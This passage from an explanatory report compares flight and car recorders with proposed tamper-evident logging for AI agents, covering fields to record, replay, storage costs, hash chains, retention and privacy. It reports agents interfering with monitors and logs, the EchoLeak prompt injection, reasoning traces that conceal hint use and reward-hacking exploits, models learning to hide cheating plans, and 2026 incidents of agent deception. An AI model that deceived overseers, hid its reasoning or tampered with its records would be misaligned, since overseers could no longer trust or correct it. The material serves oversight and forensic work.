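In March 2023, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy told an FAA meeting that the NTSB had opened investigations into six runway incursions since January (NTSB, *Federal Aviation Administration Safety Summit*, 2023). Recorders had overwritten the audio in all six. A seventh case followed in August. An NTSB letter to the Department of Transportation (2024) listed these cases among 14 investigations that missing audio had hampered since the 2018 recommendation.

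Some people in the industry doubted that longer recordings would add much. Robin Hayes, then JetBlue's chief executive, told BNN Bloomberg (2023) that there was little to gain because so much flight data was available from other sources. The JFK case is a good counterexample, because the open question was what the pilots were paying attention to, and flight data could not answer that directly.

Congress made 25-hour cockpit voice recorders mandatory in 2024, and the FAA issued its own rule on February 2, 2026. According to the FAA's August 2026 notice, *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*, airliners built since May 16, 2025 must have these recorders, and airlines must fit them to existing airliners by May 16, 2030. Business jets and other non-airliners that already have to carry a voice recorder need the 25-hour version only if they are built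 from February 2027 or, for lighter aircraft, February 2029. Europe has required 25-hour recorders on large new aircraft since 2021.

By the FAA's estimates, putting a 25-hour recorder in an existing aircraft costs nearly five times as much as choosing one for a new aircraft. A manufacturer pays at most $5,209 extra to install a 25-hour unit instead of a two-hour one, but an airline that replaces a working recorder has to buy a whole new unit for about $25,000. The FAA put the equipment cost for 23,273 existing aircraft at about $582 million and left those aircraft out of its rule, partly because of the cost. The NTSB counted only about 13,500 aircraft that would need the change. It also noted that an airplane can stay in service for more than 40 years, so a rule for new aircraft alone would have left two-hour recorders in use for decades.

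Even a 25-hour recorder eventually overwrites its audio. Three of the seven runway cases in the NTSB's letter involved delayed notification, and longer recordings would have helped in those cases only if the notification had come within about a day. Someone also has to stop the recorder before the audio is overwritten. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 as it climbed out of Portland, Oregon, and investigators lost the audio because the airline's procedures for preserving it did not work. The NTSB asked the FAA to require preservation procedures in company checklists, for ground staff as well as pilots. The FAA's *Data Preservation for Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR)* (2026), issued in July, only recommends that company manuals tell staff to pull the recorder's circuit breaker after a reportable event.

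A person can also pull the breaker to destroy evidence. The NTSB has separately pressed for measures to prevent flight recorders from being deactivated, deliberately or accidentally. A safer design would lock a copy of the relevant hours as soon as anyone reports an event, while the recorder keeps running.

### The dispute over cockpit cameras

Flight data and cockpit audio together may still not show who did what. In October 1999, EgyptAir Flight 990 dived into the Atlantic, killing all 217 people on board. The recorders captured the autopilot disconnecting, the throttles moving to idle and the fuel switches moving to cutoff, while a relief first officer repeated a phrase meaning "I rely on God". The NTSB attributed the crash to his control inputs. Egypt's aviation authority rejected that finding, arguing among other things that investigators had misunderstood the phrase.

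In April 2000, the NTSB recommended crash-protected cameras in all airliners by 2005, citing this crash and four others. According to correspondence traced by The Air Current, the FAA replied for years that it saw no compelling evidence for a mandate. In 2020 it instead said that privacy and security concerns had to come first. The question came up again in June 2025, after an Air India Boeing 787 crashed at Ahmedabad and 260 people died. Its fuel switches had moved to cutoff just after takeoff. One pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other replied that he had not.

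Investigators have found images very useful when they have had them. In 2018, a maintenance engineer happened to be filming on his phone in the cockpit of an Air Niugini 737 as it flew into the sea short of a runway in Micronesia. The footage showed a storm on the navigation screen, rain on the windshield and the instruction to pull up, which the captain ignored. Mike Poole, a flight-recorder specialist who worked on the case, told Insurance Journal that without the video people would have refused to believe that the crew kept flying when they couldn't see. In Australia, investigators used cockpit video to explain how a Robinson R66 helicopter broke up in flight, a type of accident that experts had disagreed about for decades. They found that the pilot's actions and the helicopter's design had both contributed.

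Pilots' unions dispute the value of video and worry about its misuse. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) argues that flight data is more objective than video, that investigators can misread images, and that the money would do more good elsewhere. It also fears that footage would end up on television or in disciplinary and criminal cases. Uwe Harter of the international pilots' federation added that people can tamper with video, and asked how watching colleagues die would affect pilots.

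Poole replies that a camera behind the crew, taking perhaps four frames a second, would be less intrusive than the audio recording pilots already accept. That is a fair point about what the images would show, but the images could still leak. The accident cases are also a selective sample, since people remember the investigations that video solved. They do show that images can settle a factual dispute, so the unions' stronger argument is about misuse.

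In 2023, a House bill would have required 25 hours of cockpit video as well as audio, but lawmakers removed the video requirement within about a month. An FAA committee was still working on privacy conditions in 2025. One possible compromise is to record the pilots' displays and the positions of knobs and switches without filming the pilots. The FAA said it was helping to define this approach internationally. It would have captured the storm on the Air Niugini crew's screen, but it might not show which pilot moved a fuel switch.

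### What cars record

Most new cars in the US have an event data recorder, usually inside the unit that controls the airbags. A federal rule, 49 CFR Part 563, sets a minimum standard for light vehicles that have a recorder but doesn't require them to have one. The recorder saves data when an airbag deploys or when the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 0.15 seconds. For the five seconds before the crash, it stores speed, accelerator position and brake use twice a second. It also stores how much the impact changed the car's speed and whether the driver wore a seat belt.

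A five-second recording often misses the start of the events that lead to a crash. In December 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) extended the recording period to 20 seconds and raised the sampling rate to 10 times a second. As issued, the revision applied to most vehicles built from September 2027. The data must survive standard crash tests, but Part 563, unlike the aviation standards, does not require protection against fire or deep water.

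Neither version tells investigators whether a person or a computer was driving. United Nations Regulation 157 does address this, for cars that can steer, brake and accelerate by themselves on motorways while the driver remains ready to take over. These cars need a second recorder, called a data storage system for automated driving. It logs the date and time whenever:

- the system switches on or off, with the reason it switched off;
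- the system asks the driver to take over, with the reason;
- the system starts or ends an emergency maneuver, or brings the car to a stop because the driver has not responded;
- a serious failure or a collision occurs.

The entries take up little space. A note to the regulation suggests room for 2,500 of them, or about six months of use, so the log covers routine handovers as well as crashes. But this kind of log does not record what the car's sensors detected or how hard the driver braked. To reconstruct a crash, an investigator has to match the log with data from the event data recorder, so the UN log includes an entry for the moment that recorder triggers.

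Since January 2026, China's national standard GB 44497-2024 has required a comparable recorder in new models with automated driving. The recorder logs the vehicle's motion, its surroundings and the driver's actions, as well as handovers.

These requirements apply only to cars with more automation than most drivers have. Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on some highways, but they must still watch the road. In early 2024, two Ford SUVs using it hit stationary vehicles in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people. Neither the drivers nor the system braked or steered away. The NTSB concluded in March 2026 that the drivers' overreliance on automation had contributed to the crashes, and that the cars' driver-monitoring systems had failed to detect glances away from the road.

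The NTSB also found that no federal rule requires partial-automation systems to record data during crashes. As a result, manufacturers often cannot properly report crashes, Skores reported in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*. Part 563 data could show that nobody braked, but the rule doesn't require a record of the automation's status or the warnings it gave the driver. Manufacturers can choose to store this information, so what investigators can learn depends on each company's design. Ford pointed out that the investigation found no defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise.

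NHTSA already requires manufacturers to report certain crashes involving these systems. That requirement is hard to meet, and compliance is even harder to check, when the vehicle doesn't record what the automation was doing.

### An "ethical black box" for robots

Robots that work among people have no established equivalent of the recorders in aircraft and cars. In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot and autonomous system should carry such a recorder. It would continuously record what the robot's sensors detected and relevant parts of its internal state, so that investigators could find out how and why the robot caused an accident. They called it "ethical" because they considered such a record essential for holding anyone responsible. They also argued that the public was unlikely to trust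 robots without it.

Winfield, Jirotka and colleagues published a draft open standard for data recorders in social robots in 2022. It covers sensor readings, commands to the motors and other moving parts, and the robot's control decisions. The recorder can be a separate device or a piece of software, and it is meant for near misses as well as accidents. If a care robot bumped into someone in a hallway, an investigator could use all three kinds of data to tell whether it failed to detect the person, detected them and chose the wrong action, or chose to stop but had faulty brakes.

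The researchers' RoboTIPS project also devised mock accidents to try out the recorder and the investigation process. Staged accidents are a useful but fairly weak first test, because their designers know roughly which data will explain them. No general legal requirement for an ethical black box has followed.

Control decisions are probably the hardest part to record. A recorder can store the options and the choice when a robot's program picks from a list of behaviors, but when a neural network turns camera images directly into movement, there may be no separate decision to record. AI agents raise a similar problem.

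### The privacy bargain

Recording people at work depends on an understanding about who may use the recordings, which aviation reached after a leak. In 1988, the crew of Delta Flight 1141 joked about the flight attendants' dating habits and about getting the conversation on the recorder in case they crashed. Moments later they crashed because they had not set the wing flaps properly for takeoff. After the audio leaked and television stations broadcast it, Congress barred the NTSB from releasing cockpit recordings, though the agency may publish the parts of a transcript that are relevant to the accident.

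FAA rules also bar the agency from using the recordings to fine pilots or take action against their licenses. But in its 2026 rule, the FAA acknowledged that it can't control what an airline does with a recording once the airline gets the recorder back. Thirty-seven of the 114 comments on the proposal raised privacy, and several warned that pilots who feared their employer might listen would speak less freely in the cockpit. That would be a safety problem, because crews catch each other's mistakes by talking.

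The Driver Privacy Act of 2015 makes a car's event data the property of the car's owner or lessee. Others generally need consent or a court order to retrieve it, except in cases such as federal safety investigations.

In May 2026, the aviation arrangement failed in a way its designers had not anticipated. UPS Flight 2976 had crashed at Louisville, Kentucky, the previous November, killing 15 people. NTSB investigators heard an unexplained ringing on the cockpit recording and made spectrograms to analyze it. A spectrogram is a picture of sound with time on one axis and pitch on the other, where brightness or color shows the strength of each pitch. The agency put the images in its public docket, the online file of evidence for an investigation.

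Scott Manley, an engineer and YouTuber, said online that the images might hold enough information to recover the voices. John McElhone, who runs a small turbine company and says he knows nothing about audio, then recovered them in about 10 minutes with AI coding tools, according to Michigan Public's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private* (2026). He kept his version private, but others posted theirs. The clip that spread covered the last 30 seconds of the flight (Skores, *A PDF let the internet hear the final words in the cockpit*, 2026).

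An NTSB spokesperson told Skores that nobody had known audio could be recreated from a picture, but signal-processing researchers had published a standard method in 1984. A spectrogram leaves out the exact alignment of the sound waves, but software can estimate it well enough to make speech recognizable. McElhone said the AI had used existing tools and that writing the code by hand would have taken much longer. AI mostly removed the need for expertise, which had helped protect the audio without anyone planning it.

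The NTSB closed public access to all its investigation dockets while it looked for similar material (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB Temporarily Pulls Public Docket System*). By the end of May it had restored most of them, including the one for the UPS crash, but 41 remained under review. Homendy urged social media platforms to take the posts down. Manley, a pilot, said that the agency should not have published the images and that he should have warned it privately.

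An organization that promises to protect a recording therefore also has to protect anything derived from it, and have someone try to reconstruct the recording from that material before publishing any of it. The incident also strengthens the unions' case against cameras, because the NTSB released enough for strangers to hear the pilots' last words despite a legal ban, soundproofed listening rooms and decades of practice.

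## What to record about an AI system and how to protect the record

In some ways an AI agent is easier to record than an aircraft. Nearly everything it receives and does already passes through software as data, so a recorder can keep an exact copy without sensors or a fireproof case. The bigger risks are that a person or the agent alters the record, or that nobody keeps the part that would explain a failure.

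### An agent recorder, field by field

An agent consists of a model and the software around it, often called scaffolding or a harness. The harness assembles the text that goes into the model, reads the output and carries out the tool calls. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends storing the inputs and outputs of each component separately. Otherwise, an investigator may not be able to tell whether the model failed to respond to an error message or the harness never passed it on.

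Their list covers activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools. According to the National Law Review's summary, the evidence practice in the *Key Practices* also calls for preserving model weights, intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), test environments, network logs and rejected tool calls. The table combines the two lists and adds a few items. Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and each has an ID number.

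| Field | What the recorder stores | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers and times | An ID for each agent, task and session, and the time of every entry | Which agent acted, and in what order did things happen? |
| Model and software versions | The exact weights, harness code, tool versions and sampling settings | Did an update introduce the fault, and which other agents share it? |
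| System prompt | The developer's standing instructions, as they stood at the time | Did the developer's own instructions lead to the action? |
| User input | Every message and file from the user | Did anyone ask for this? |
| Sampled tokens | The ID numbers of the tokens the model produced | What did the model output before the harness processed it? |
| Reasoning trace | The full intermediate text, not a summary | What plan or assumption came before the action? |
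| Tool calls | Every attempted call, including those that failed or that a safeguard rejected | What did the agent try to do? |
| Tool results | Returned data, errors, and the tool's state before and after | What information did the agent have, and did it contain a hidden command? |
| Permissions | Credentials and access rights, and who granted them | Did someone allow this, or did the agent get around a limit? |
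| Network traffic | Destinations, times and volumes, including blocked connections | What left the environment, and whom did it reach? |
| Safeguard decisions | Each filter's input, score, threshold and verdict | Did the safeguard miss the action, or flag it without stopping it? |
| Human interventions | Approvals, refusals and shutdowns, and what the person saw at the time | Did a person approve this, and on what information? |

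In the earlier example, where the task timed out before a login command ran, the tool-call field would contain the command and the network field would show no connection. The system prompt and user input would show that nobody had asked for a connection. Together, these records are enough to classify the event as a near miss.

Rejected and unfinished calls matter most for near misses, because a log of completed actions omits any action that a safeguard stopped. The harness should record each call before it runs and add the result as a separate entry. If the system crashes in between, the log will still show the call, without a result. Investigators of the two Boeing 737 crashes of the 1990s lacked this kind of separate record of command and movement.

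A conversation log alone can also miss causes on the developer's side. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok brought up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and the company traced this to a change in the system prompt. A month earlier, an OpenAI update had made GPT-4o overly flattering. OpenAI wrote that several changes had each looked beneficial but might have caused the problem together. Ezell and colleagues therefore want developers to keep a change log for every version, covering the training data, feedback, learning methods and scaffolding.

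The recorder also has to keep the input to each model call exactly as the harness sent it. On a long task, the harness may drop or summarize older text to make room. An instruction not to contact outside computers could then still appear at the top of the transcript but be missing from the input the model received at step 300.

Some facts about an agent's tools never appear in its own log. An agent working in a web browser may leave a series of screenshots, but these won't show that the user accepted a data-collection policy in a previous session. Ezell and colleagues suggest recording the state of a tool, such as the contents of a shopping cart, before, during and after the agent uses it. They also suggest recording whether the agent used the user's credentials, the developer's, or an account it had created.

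Their example of a poorly documented failure is EchoLeak, a 2025 vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. A malicious email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data, and Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. Public advisories described what happened but not why Copilot complied. It may have failed to tell the hidden command from a genuine request, or it may have identified the command as malicious and followed it anyway. To determine which happened and whether the fix is adequate, an investigator would need the email as Copilot ingested it, the intermediate prompts, the reasoning trace and the change log for its defenses.

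No official format for these records exists yet. NIST is considering expanding its log management guide to cover AI telemetry and forensic evidence, according to MeriTalk. The guide has had no meaningful update in two decades, according to Mondaq's *OMB Overhauls Federal Cyber Logging Requirements, Providing Clarity For Private Sector*.

### Why running the agent again may not reproduce the failure

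Engineers usually investigate a software fault by trying to reproduce it. This is harder with AI because a system may produce different outputs under similar conditions, according to *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, ExecutiveGov's report on a May 2026 workshop.

Sampling is one reason that running a model again may not reproduce its output. The model calculates a probability for every token that could come next, and the software normally picks one at random, favoring the more likely ones. Even if each token had a 99 percent chance of coming out the same, a second run would reproduce a 200-token passage only about 13 percent of the time.

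An engineer can turn off random sampling so that the software always picks the most likely token, but rounding can still change the result. For example, if a computer that keeps only three digits adds 0.4 to 100 twice, it rounds back to 100 each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds to 101. On a shared server, the order of such additions can depend on how many other requests the server is handling.

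In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab gave an open model the same prompt 1,000 times with random sampling off and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and eight gave it as "New York City". When the researchers made the order of the calculations independent of server load, all 1,000 responses were identical, but the model ran more slowly.

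The outside world also changes between runs. Someone edits a web page, a password expires, or the company that the agent broke into fixes the security flaw. An investigator can avoid this problem by giving the agent the recorded result of each tool call instead of contacting the real system. Google has used a related method to test new strategies. Its Dream-RSI research turns records of past work into a "replay simulator", according to Shivam in *AI agents are turning past work into test beds and reusable knowledge*. But replaying recorded results fails if the agent makes a call that it didn't make in the original run, because there is no result to return. The investigator then needs a saved copy of the environment.

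Failing to reproduce an event is weak evidence that the event was a fluke or that a fix has worked. If a failure occurs in one run out of 500, then 100 new runs have an 82 percent chance of missing it. It would take about 1,500 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

Starting just before the failure is often more efficient. The investigator restores the recorded context and samples the next action many times. If 40 of 1,000 continuations contain the same login command, the investigator can compare that 4 percent rate with the rate after a repair.

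### Recomputing what happened inside the model

A model computes a large set of intermediate numbers, called activations, for every token it processes. Researchers can search these for signs of a behavior. According to Inc. Russia, the AI company Goodfire sells a monitoring tool that applies small classifiers to activations, which are harder to fake than outward behavior.

A developer rarely needs to store a model's activations, because they can be recomputed. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, the activations at each token depend only on the model's weights, that token and the tokens before it. Randomness enters when the software picks the next token, so if the recorder stores every chosen token, an investigator can recompute the activations by loading the same weights and running the model on the recorded tokens. This is usually faster than the original run, because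 the model can process many known tokens in parallel.

The same rounding differences make the result approximate. They matter less here than in a new run, because the recorded tokens keep the text identical to the original. Small differences can still have larger effects in some models, notably those that send each token through only a few of their internal sections, where a tiny change may alter which sections process the token.

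A developer can recompute a model's activations later only if the recorder stores token IDs, because the same text can sometimes divide into tokens in more than one way. The recorder also has to store images as the model received them and the weights as the server used them, including any compression or add-on modules. A developer who keeps the tokens but deletes the weights can still read what the agent did but can't recompute the activations, so it makes sense to keep each set of weights for as long as any log that depends on it.

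A classifier invented next year could also analyze a run recorded today. This is an advantage over flight recorders, which could never recover a measurement nobody thought to take.

### The storage sum

Suppose that 1,200 agents each process 2 million tokens, and that a token ID takes 4 bytes. The storage needed is:

1,200 × 2,000,000 × 4 bytes = 9.6 billion bytes, or 9.6 gigabytes (GB)

That fits on a cheap memory stick. Now suppose that the developer stores activations as well. A model with 100 layers and 10,000 two-byte numbers per layer produces 2 megabytes (MB) for each token:

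1,200 × 2,000,000 × 2 MB = 4.8 billion MB, or 4.8 petabytes (PB)

The activations take up 500,000 times as much space as the tokens. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing the tokens would cost about 19 cents a month and storing the activations would cost $96,000.

Other parts of the record are intermediate in size. If each agent also took 5,000 screenshots of 200 kilobytes each, the screenshots would add 1.2 TB. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take about 2 TB at two bytes per parameter, but all the agents running on that model can share one copy.

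Recording training takes more storage because the weights keep changing. A thousand checkpoints of the same model would take 2 PB. The *Key Practices* call for weights and checkpoints only to the extent that an investigation needs them, so a developer could keep recent checkpoints for a short time and save the relevant ones when a monitor raises an alarm. This works only if the alarm comes before the developer deletes those checkpoints.

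Reading the record is harder than storing it. At three-quarters of a word per token, 2.4 billion tokens are 1.8 billion words, which would take one person about 60 working years to read. According to Inc. Russia, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one of three auditors who examined the July incident, said there was too much data to work out what had happened without AI.

AI summaries must not replace the original log entries. CISA's logging guide treats AI outputs as derived data, not authoritative records of events, according to Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* (2026). The guide also warns against leaving the only lasting copy of an event in the analysis platform that processed it.

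### Protecting the record, step by step

Agents have interfered with monitors and logs, so an agent must not be able to alter its own record. Employees may also want to hide a mistake. CISA's guide calls logging a "security-critical capability" whose compromise can corrupt evidence and prevent detection. The recorder can be protected as follows:

1. Put the storage out of reach. The harness and the network gateway write the entries, and the agent does not. They use an account that can add entries but cannot read, change or delete them. The passwords for managing the storage never enter the agent's environment.
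2. Stop the agent if recording stops. The harness saves each tool call before running it, and runs nothing if the save fails. The *Key Practices* similarly call for shutdown policies that cover monitor outages and tampering, The Vanguard USA reports.
3. Use a clock that the agent can't set. A White House memo on federal agencies' logs requires time stamps synchronized over a network, according to Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026). For stronger proof, an outside service can sign a fingerprint of the log together with the time, which shows that the log existed by then.
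4. Chain the entries together, so that changing one affects all the later ones.
5. Send the latest link in the chain to someone outside the company.

The chain in step 4 uses a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. Each fingerprint depends on the record's contents and on the fingerprint before it. In a toy version, we multiply the previous fingerprint by 7, add a number that stands for the new record's contents, and keep the last two digits. The chain starts at 10.

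| Record | Contents | Number for contents | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent lists the files | 41 | 10 × 7 + 41 = 111 | 11 |
| 2 | Agent requests an outside login; filter refuses | 17 | 11 × 7 + 17 = 94 | 94 |
| 3 | Task ends | 68 | 94 × 7 + 68 = 726 | 26 |

Suppose someone rewrites record 2 to hide the login attempt, and the number for its contents becomes 25. The fingerprint should now be 02 (11 × 7 + 25 = 102), which doesn't match the stored 94. If the forger changes the 94 to 02, record 3's fingerprint should be 82 (2 × 7 + 68), but the stored value is 26. The forger would have to recalculate every later fingerprint as well.

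The toy rule is easy to cheat because it has only 100 possible fingerprints. A real hash function such as SHA-256 has 2^256, and nobody knows a practical way to find a different record with the same fingerprint.

But even a real chain doesn't protect against someone who controls the whole store. They can rewrite record 2 and recalculate the fingerprints from there on. They can also delete records from the end. If they delete record 3, the first two records still have the correct fingerprints, 11 and 94, so checking them doesn't reveal the deletion.

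The last step exposes both forgeries, because an outside auditor already knows from the recorder that the log has three records and ends in 26. If the recorder sends a new anchor every minute, the only entries a forger can alter undetected are those made since the last anchor. The recorder should also write an entry at regular intervals, even when nothing is happening, so that a long gap is noticeable.

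The auditor learns nothing about the contents from a fingerprint. (A short, predictable entry is an exception, because someone could hash likely guesses and compare them. Adding a secret random number to each entry prevents this.)

A chain shows only that nobody has changed the entries since the recorder wrote them. A misconfigured harness that never records network traffic will still produce an intact chain. CISA's guide includes a checklist item on whether an organization could detect that its logging had degraded. One simple test is to have an agent perform a known series of actions, including some that the filters should reject, and check that every one appears in the log.

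### Logs kept by the systems an agent touches

The best check on an agent's record is a log kept by someone other than the agent's operator. When an agent signs in to a company's email or downloads a file from its cloud storage, those systems log the event themselves. Parnes advises companies to keep such logs out of the agent's reach and to treat the agent's own description of its actions as a claim rather than evidence. If the recorder shows three logins to a server and the server's log shows five, either the recorder missed some logins or another agent used the same account.

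He also points out that the *Key Practices* ask developers to monitor the model, harness, host and network, but do not name the identity layer, which is the accounts, access tokens and permissions through which a deployed agent acts. This criticism seems right for deployed agents, since identity logs may be the best evidence an outside firm has.

These logs are much less useful if agents share credentials. If 10 agents use one service account, the email system's log will list one user, and nobody can tell from it which agent sent a message. Parnes recommends that each agent have its own short-lived credential. If the recorder stores that credential's ID with each tool call, an investigator can match the recorder's log to the email system's.

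Simon Willison, a technology blogger who has followed this year's incidents, prefers detailed network logs to AI monitors. He told Inc. Russia that a model might suspect that another model was watching and try to deceive it. He also said that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had monitored its network carefully enough.

Product makers can help investigators by building in ways to collect evidence. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has urged manufacturers of firewalls and similar devices to do this, so that investigators don't have to reverse-engineer a product to find out what happened to it. In response to the objection that such features help attackers, the NCSC says they strengthen security if the interfaces are well designed and require authentication, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Calls on Vendors to Embed ‘Forensic Observability’ in Network Devices*. The same reasoning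 applies to agent software, where investigators should need a separate login to access the log, and the log should record each time they do.

### How long to keep it

Legal minimums exist for some systems, but none was written with an agent's full trajectory in mind.

| Rule or practice | What it covers | Period |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Automatic logs of high-risk systems | At least six months |
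| US federal baseline, May 2026 | Federal agencies' cybersecurity logs | Searchable for six months, retrievable for 12 |
| Earlier US baseline, 2021 | Priority cybersecurity logs of federal agencies | 12 months in active storage, 18 in cold storage |
| Anthropic's default, as Ezell and colleagues described it in 2025 | Customers' inputs and outputs | 30 days; up to two years for detected violations of its usage policies |
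| Zero-retention agreements | Data of approved customers | None, unless the law requires it |

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and let providers and users monitor how the system works. The provider and the organization using the system must keep any logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. These duties take effect with the other high-risk rules.

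The Act specifies log contents in detail only for certain biometric systems, whose logs must record the start and end time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. It does not specify whether an agent's provider must keep tokens, reasoning traces or rejected tool calls. Providers of general-purpose models have no equivalent duty to log activity, although the Code of Practice commits signatories to keeping their documentation of serious incidents for at least five years.

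The US logging baseline is shorter than the one it replaced because most agencies couldn't meet the old requirements. The government introduced those after the SolarWinds hack, when several agencies lacked the logs they needed to investigate. The Government Accountability Office found that 20 of 23 agencies had not reached the required level by the August 2023 deadline. The Office of Management and Budget's new memo says that keeping vast quantities of logs without clear utility was neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. Agencies must submit new logging plans by November 18, according to Federal News Network's *CISA wants agencies to maximize 'insight' from cyber data logging* (2026).

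AI developers can learn from that experience without copying the numbers. CISA distinguishes between data that staff can search immediately, data they can retrieve from cheaper storage, and data they keep in unalterable form as evidence. An agent's tool calls and safeguard decisions should stay immediately searchable for several months. Full token records can move to cheaper storage sooner. Once someone reports an incident or near miss, the relevant records should automatically be preserved in unalterable form.

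The 2026 incidents suggest that 30 days is too short. A 30-day log would have been deleted before Anthropic detected the false police tip (after 72 days) or Google confirmed Gemini's breaches (after about four months). Anthropic's 30-day default concerned customer data, so it does not show how long either company kept records of its own tests. Six months would have covered both incidents, but with only about two months to spare for Google's. Twelve months seems a sensible minimum for agents that can reach outside systems, especially since the token records take up little space.

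### Privacy, trade secrets, cost and lawsuits

A complete record of an agent's work may contain a user's emails, medical questions and bank details, as well as information about people who never agreed to use the agent. Some of this information is there only because the agent opened the wrong file. Privacy is the strongest argument against keeping complete records for a long time.

Developers can keep logs longer when the risk is higher. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it if an event needs investigation. Developers could keep logs longer from the start for agents that make purchases, help with financial decisions or view weapon-related content. The recorder can also replace passwords with labels before it stores a log, and a developer can require two people to approve any access to a full log.

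Deleting one person's data is difficult if the records form a chain, because removing an entry breaks the links. The usual solution is to encrypt each record with its own key and calculate the fingerprint from the encrypted version. To delete a record, the developer destroys its key. Nobody can then read the entry, but the chain can still be verified. Developers would need legal advice on whether this counts as erasure under the data protection law that applies to them.

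Activations, summaries and search indexes need the same protection because, like the NTSB's spectrograms, they can reveal much of the material behind them.

Incidents involving customers with zero-retention agreements are harder to investigate because the provider has no records to examine. Ezell and colleagues note that strict eligibility rules may reduce misuse by such customers. Alternatively, the customer could store the recorder's output while the provider keeps only the fingerprints. After an incident, the customer could hand over the log, and the provider could use the fingerprints to check that it was complete.

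Trade secrets are more a reason to restrict access to the record than a reason not to keep one. System prompts, harness code and weights are valuable, and stolen weights could be dangerous. But a developer can let investigators use the same model version on its own premises or through a restricted interface without handing these over, as Ezell and colleagues propose. The incident report would need only a redacted log, the exact model and system version, non-sensitive settings and a description of the tools.

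Cost is a weak reason not to store text. A company that runs a million tasks a day at 100,000 tokens each would produce 400 GB of token records a day, or 146 TB a year. At the price assumed earlier, storing a full year of records would cost about $2,900 a month. Indexing, backups and staff would add to that. Screenshots, network captures and copies of environments could cost far more, so they are the records to sample or delete early.

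Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that an organization that cannot see how its system behaved may misjudge the scope of an incident and have to suspend the whole system. With a good log, it might be able to shut down only one version of one agent.

Litigation risk is probably the biggest deterrent to record-keeping. A reasoning trace that contains a plan to get around a safeguard would look very bad in court. The National Law Review advises companies to prepare before an incident by reconciling the *Key Practices* with their deletion schedules, privacy duties and procedures for preserving evidence for lawsuits. It also suggests having a lawyer direct investigations where appropriate, to preserve legal privilege.

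Legal privilege may protect the analysis, but in the US it generally does not cover the underlying facts. A company is better off with a written retention schedule that it follows consistently and an automatic hold that suspends deletion when a dispute is likely. Destroying logs at that point can itself lead to penalties. The record may also help the company, for example by showing that a user gave the instruction or that a filter worked. Lawmakers could restrict the use of recorder data in fines and lawsuits, as the FAA does with cockpit recordings in its own enforcement. No general protection of this kind exists for AI agents.

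### What a complete record still leaves open

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested how often a reasoning trace leaves out something that influenced the answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. The hint appeared in the reasoning trace in only 25 percent of those cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek R1. In another experiment, models trained on tasks with flawed scoring learned to exploit the flaws in more than 99 percent of cases, but in most of the tasks, less than 2 percent of their traces included any mention of the exploit.

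Training can make a model's reasoning trace even less reliable. Ezell and colleagues cite OpenAI research in which an agent's trace stated a plan to cheat on a coding test by skipping checks. When the researchers penalized this kind of reasoning, models could learn to hide it and still misbehave. An investigator should put less trust in a trace from a model trained on the content of its reasoning, so the version field should state whether the developer did this.

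Those were 2025 models, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. Inc. Russia reports that agents in the July incident left signs of deception in their written reasoning, and that Zack Korman, who runs a company that makes monitoring systems, called such reasoning the most reliable indicator of a problem. But according to a TechRadar opinion piece, *We can’t control AI if we can’t control where it gets its information from*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that the company was becoming less able to rely on monitoring such reasoning, as it grows more complex and models get better at manipulating it.

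These findings are compatible if investigators treat the trace as better evidence of deception than of its absence. A plan to deceive in the trace is a strong reason to investigate, but an innocent-looking trace is weak evidence that nothing is wrong, because a model can act on something that doesn't appear in its trace.

Investigators can test a suspected cause better with the rest of the record. Suppose an investigator thinks that a hidden sentence on a web page led an agent to email a price list to a stranger. They can restore the recorded context and sample the next action 200 times with the sentence and 200 times without it. If the agent sends the email 150 times with the sentence and twice without it, the sentence almost certainly mattered, whatever the trace contains. This test doesn't show how the model's weights produced the response, which current methods for interpreting activations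 can explain only in part.

Some agents will keep no logs, because anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own computers and switch off the logging. Developers of the software that runs such models could include a recorder that is on by default. This would help honest users investigate their own failures, but it would not stop someone who wanted to avoid leaving evidence. Without the agent's own logs, investigators would have to rely on logs from the systems it reached, and perhaps from a cloud provider whose computers it used.

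## Watching routine operation for departures from safety limits

Most flights that break a safety limit still land normally, so nobody investigates them. Flight data monitoring lets an airline learn from them anyway. AI developers now monitor their agents in a similar way, but several of the failures disclosed in 2026 happened in tests that this monitoring didn't cover.

### How an airline monitors ordinary flights

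Airlines usually take the data from a quick access recorder, which stores much the same measurements as the crash-protected recorder but is easier to download from. A standard example of what they look for is an unstable approach, in which an aircraft near the ground is too fast, too steep or not ready to land. Such an aircraft is more likely to run off the runway or come down short of it.

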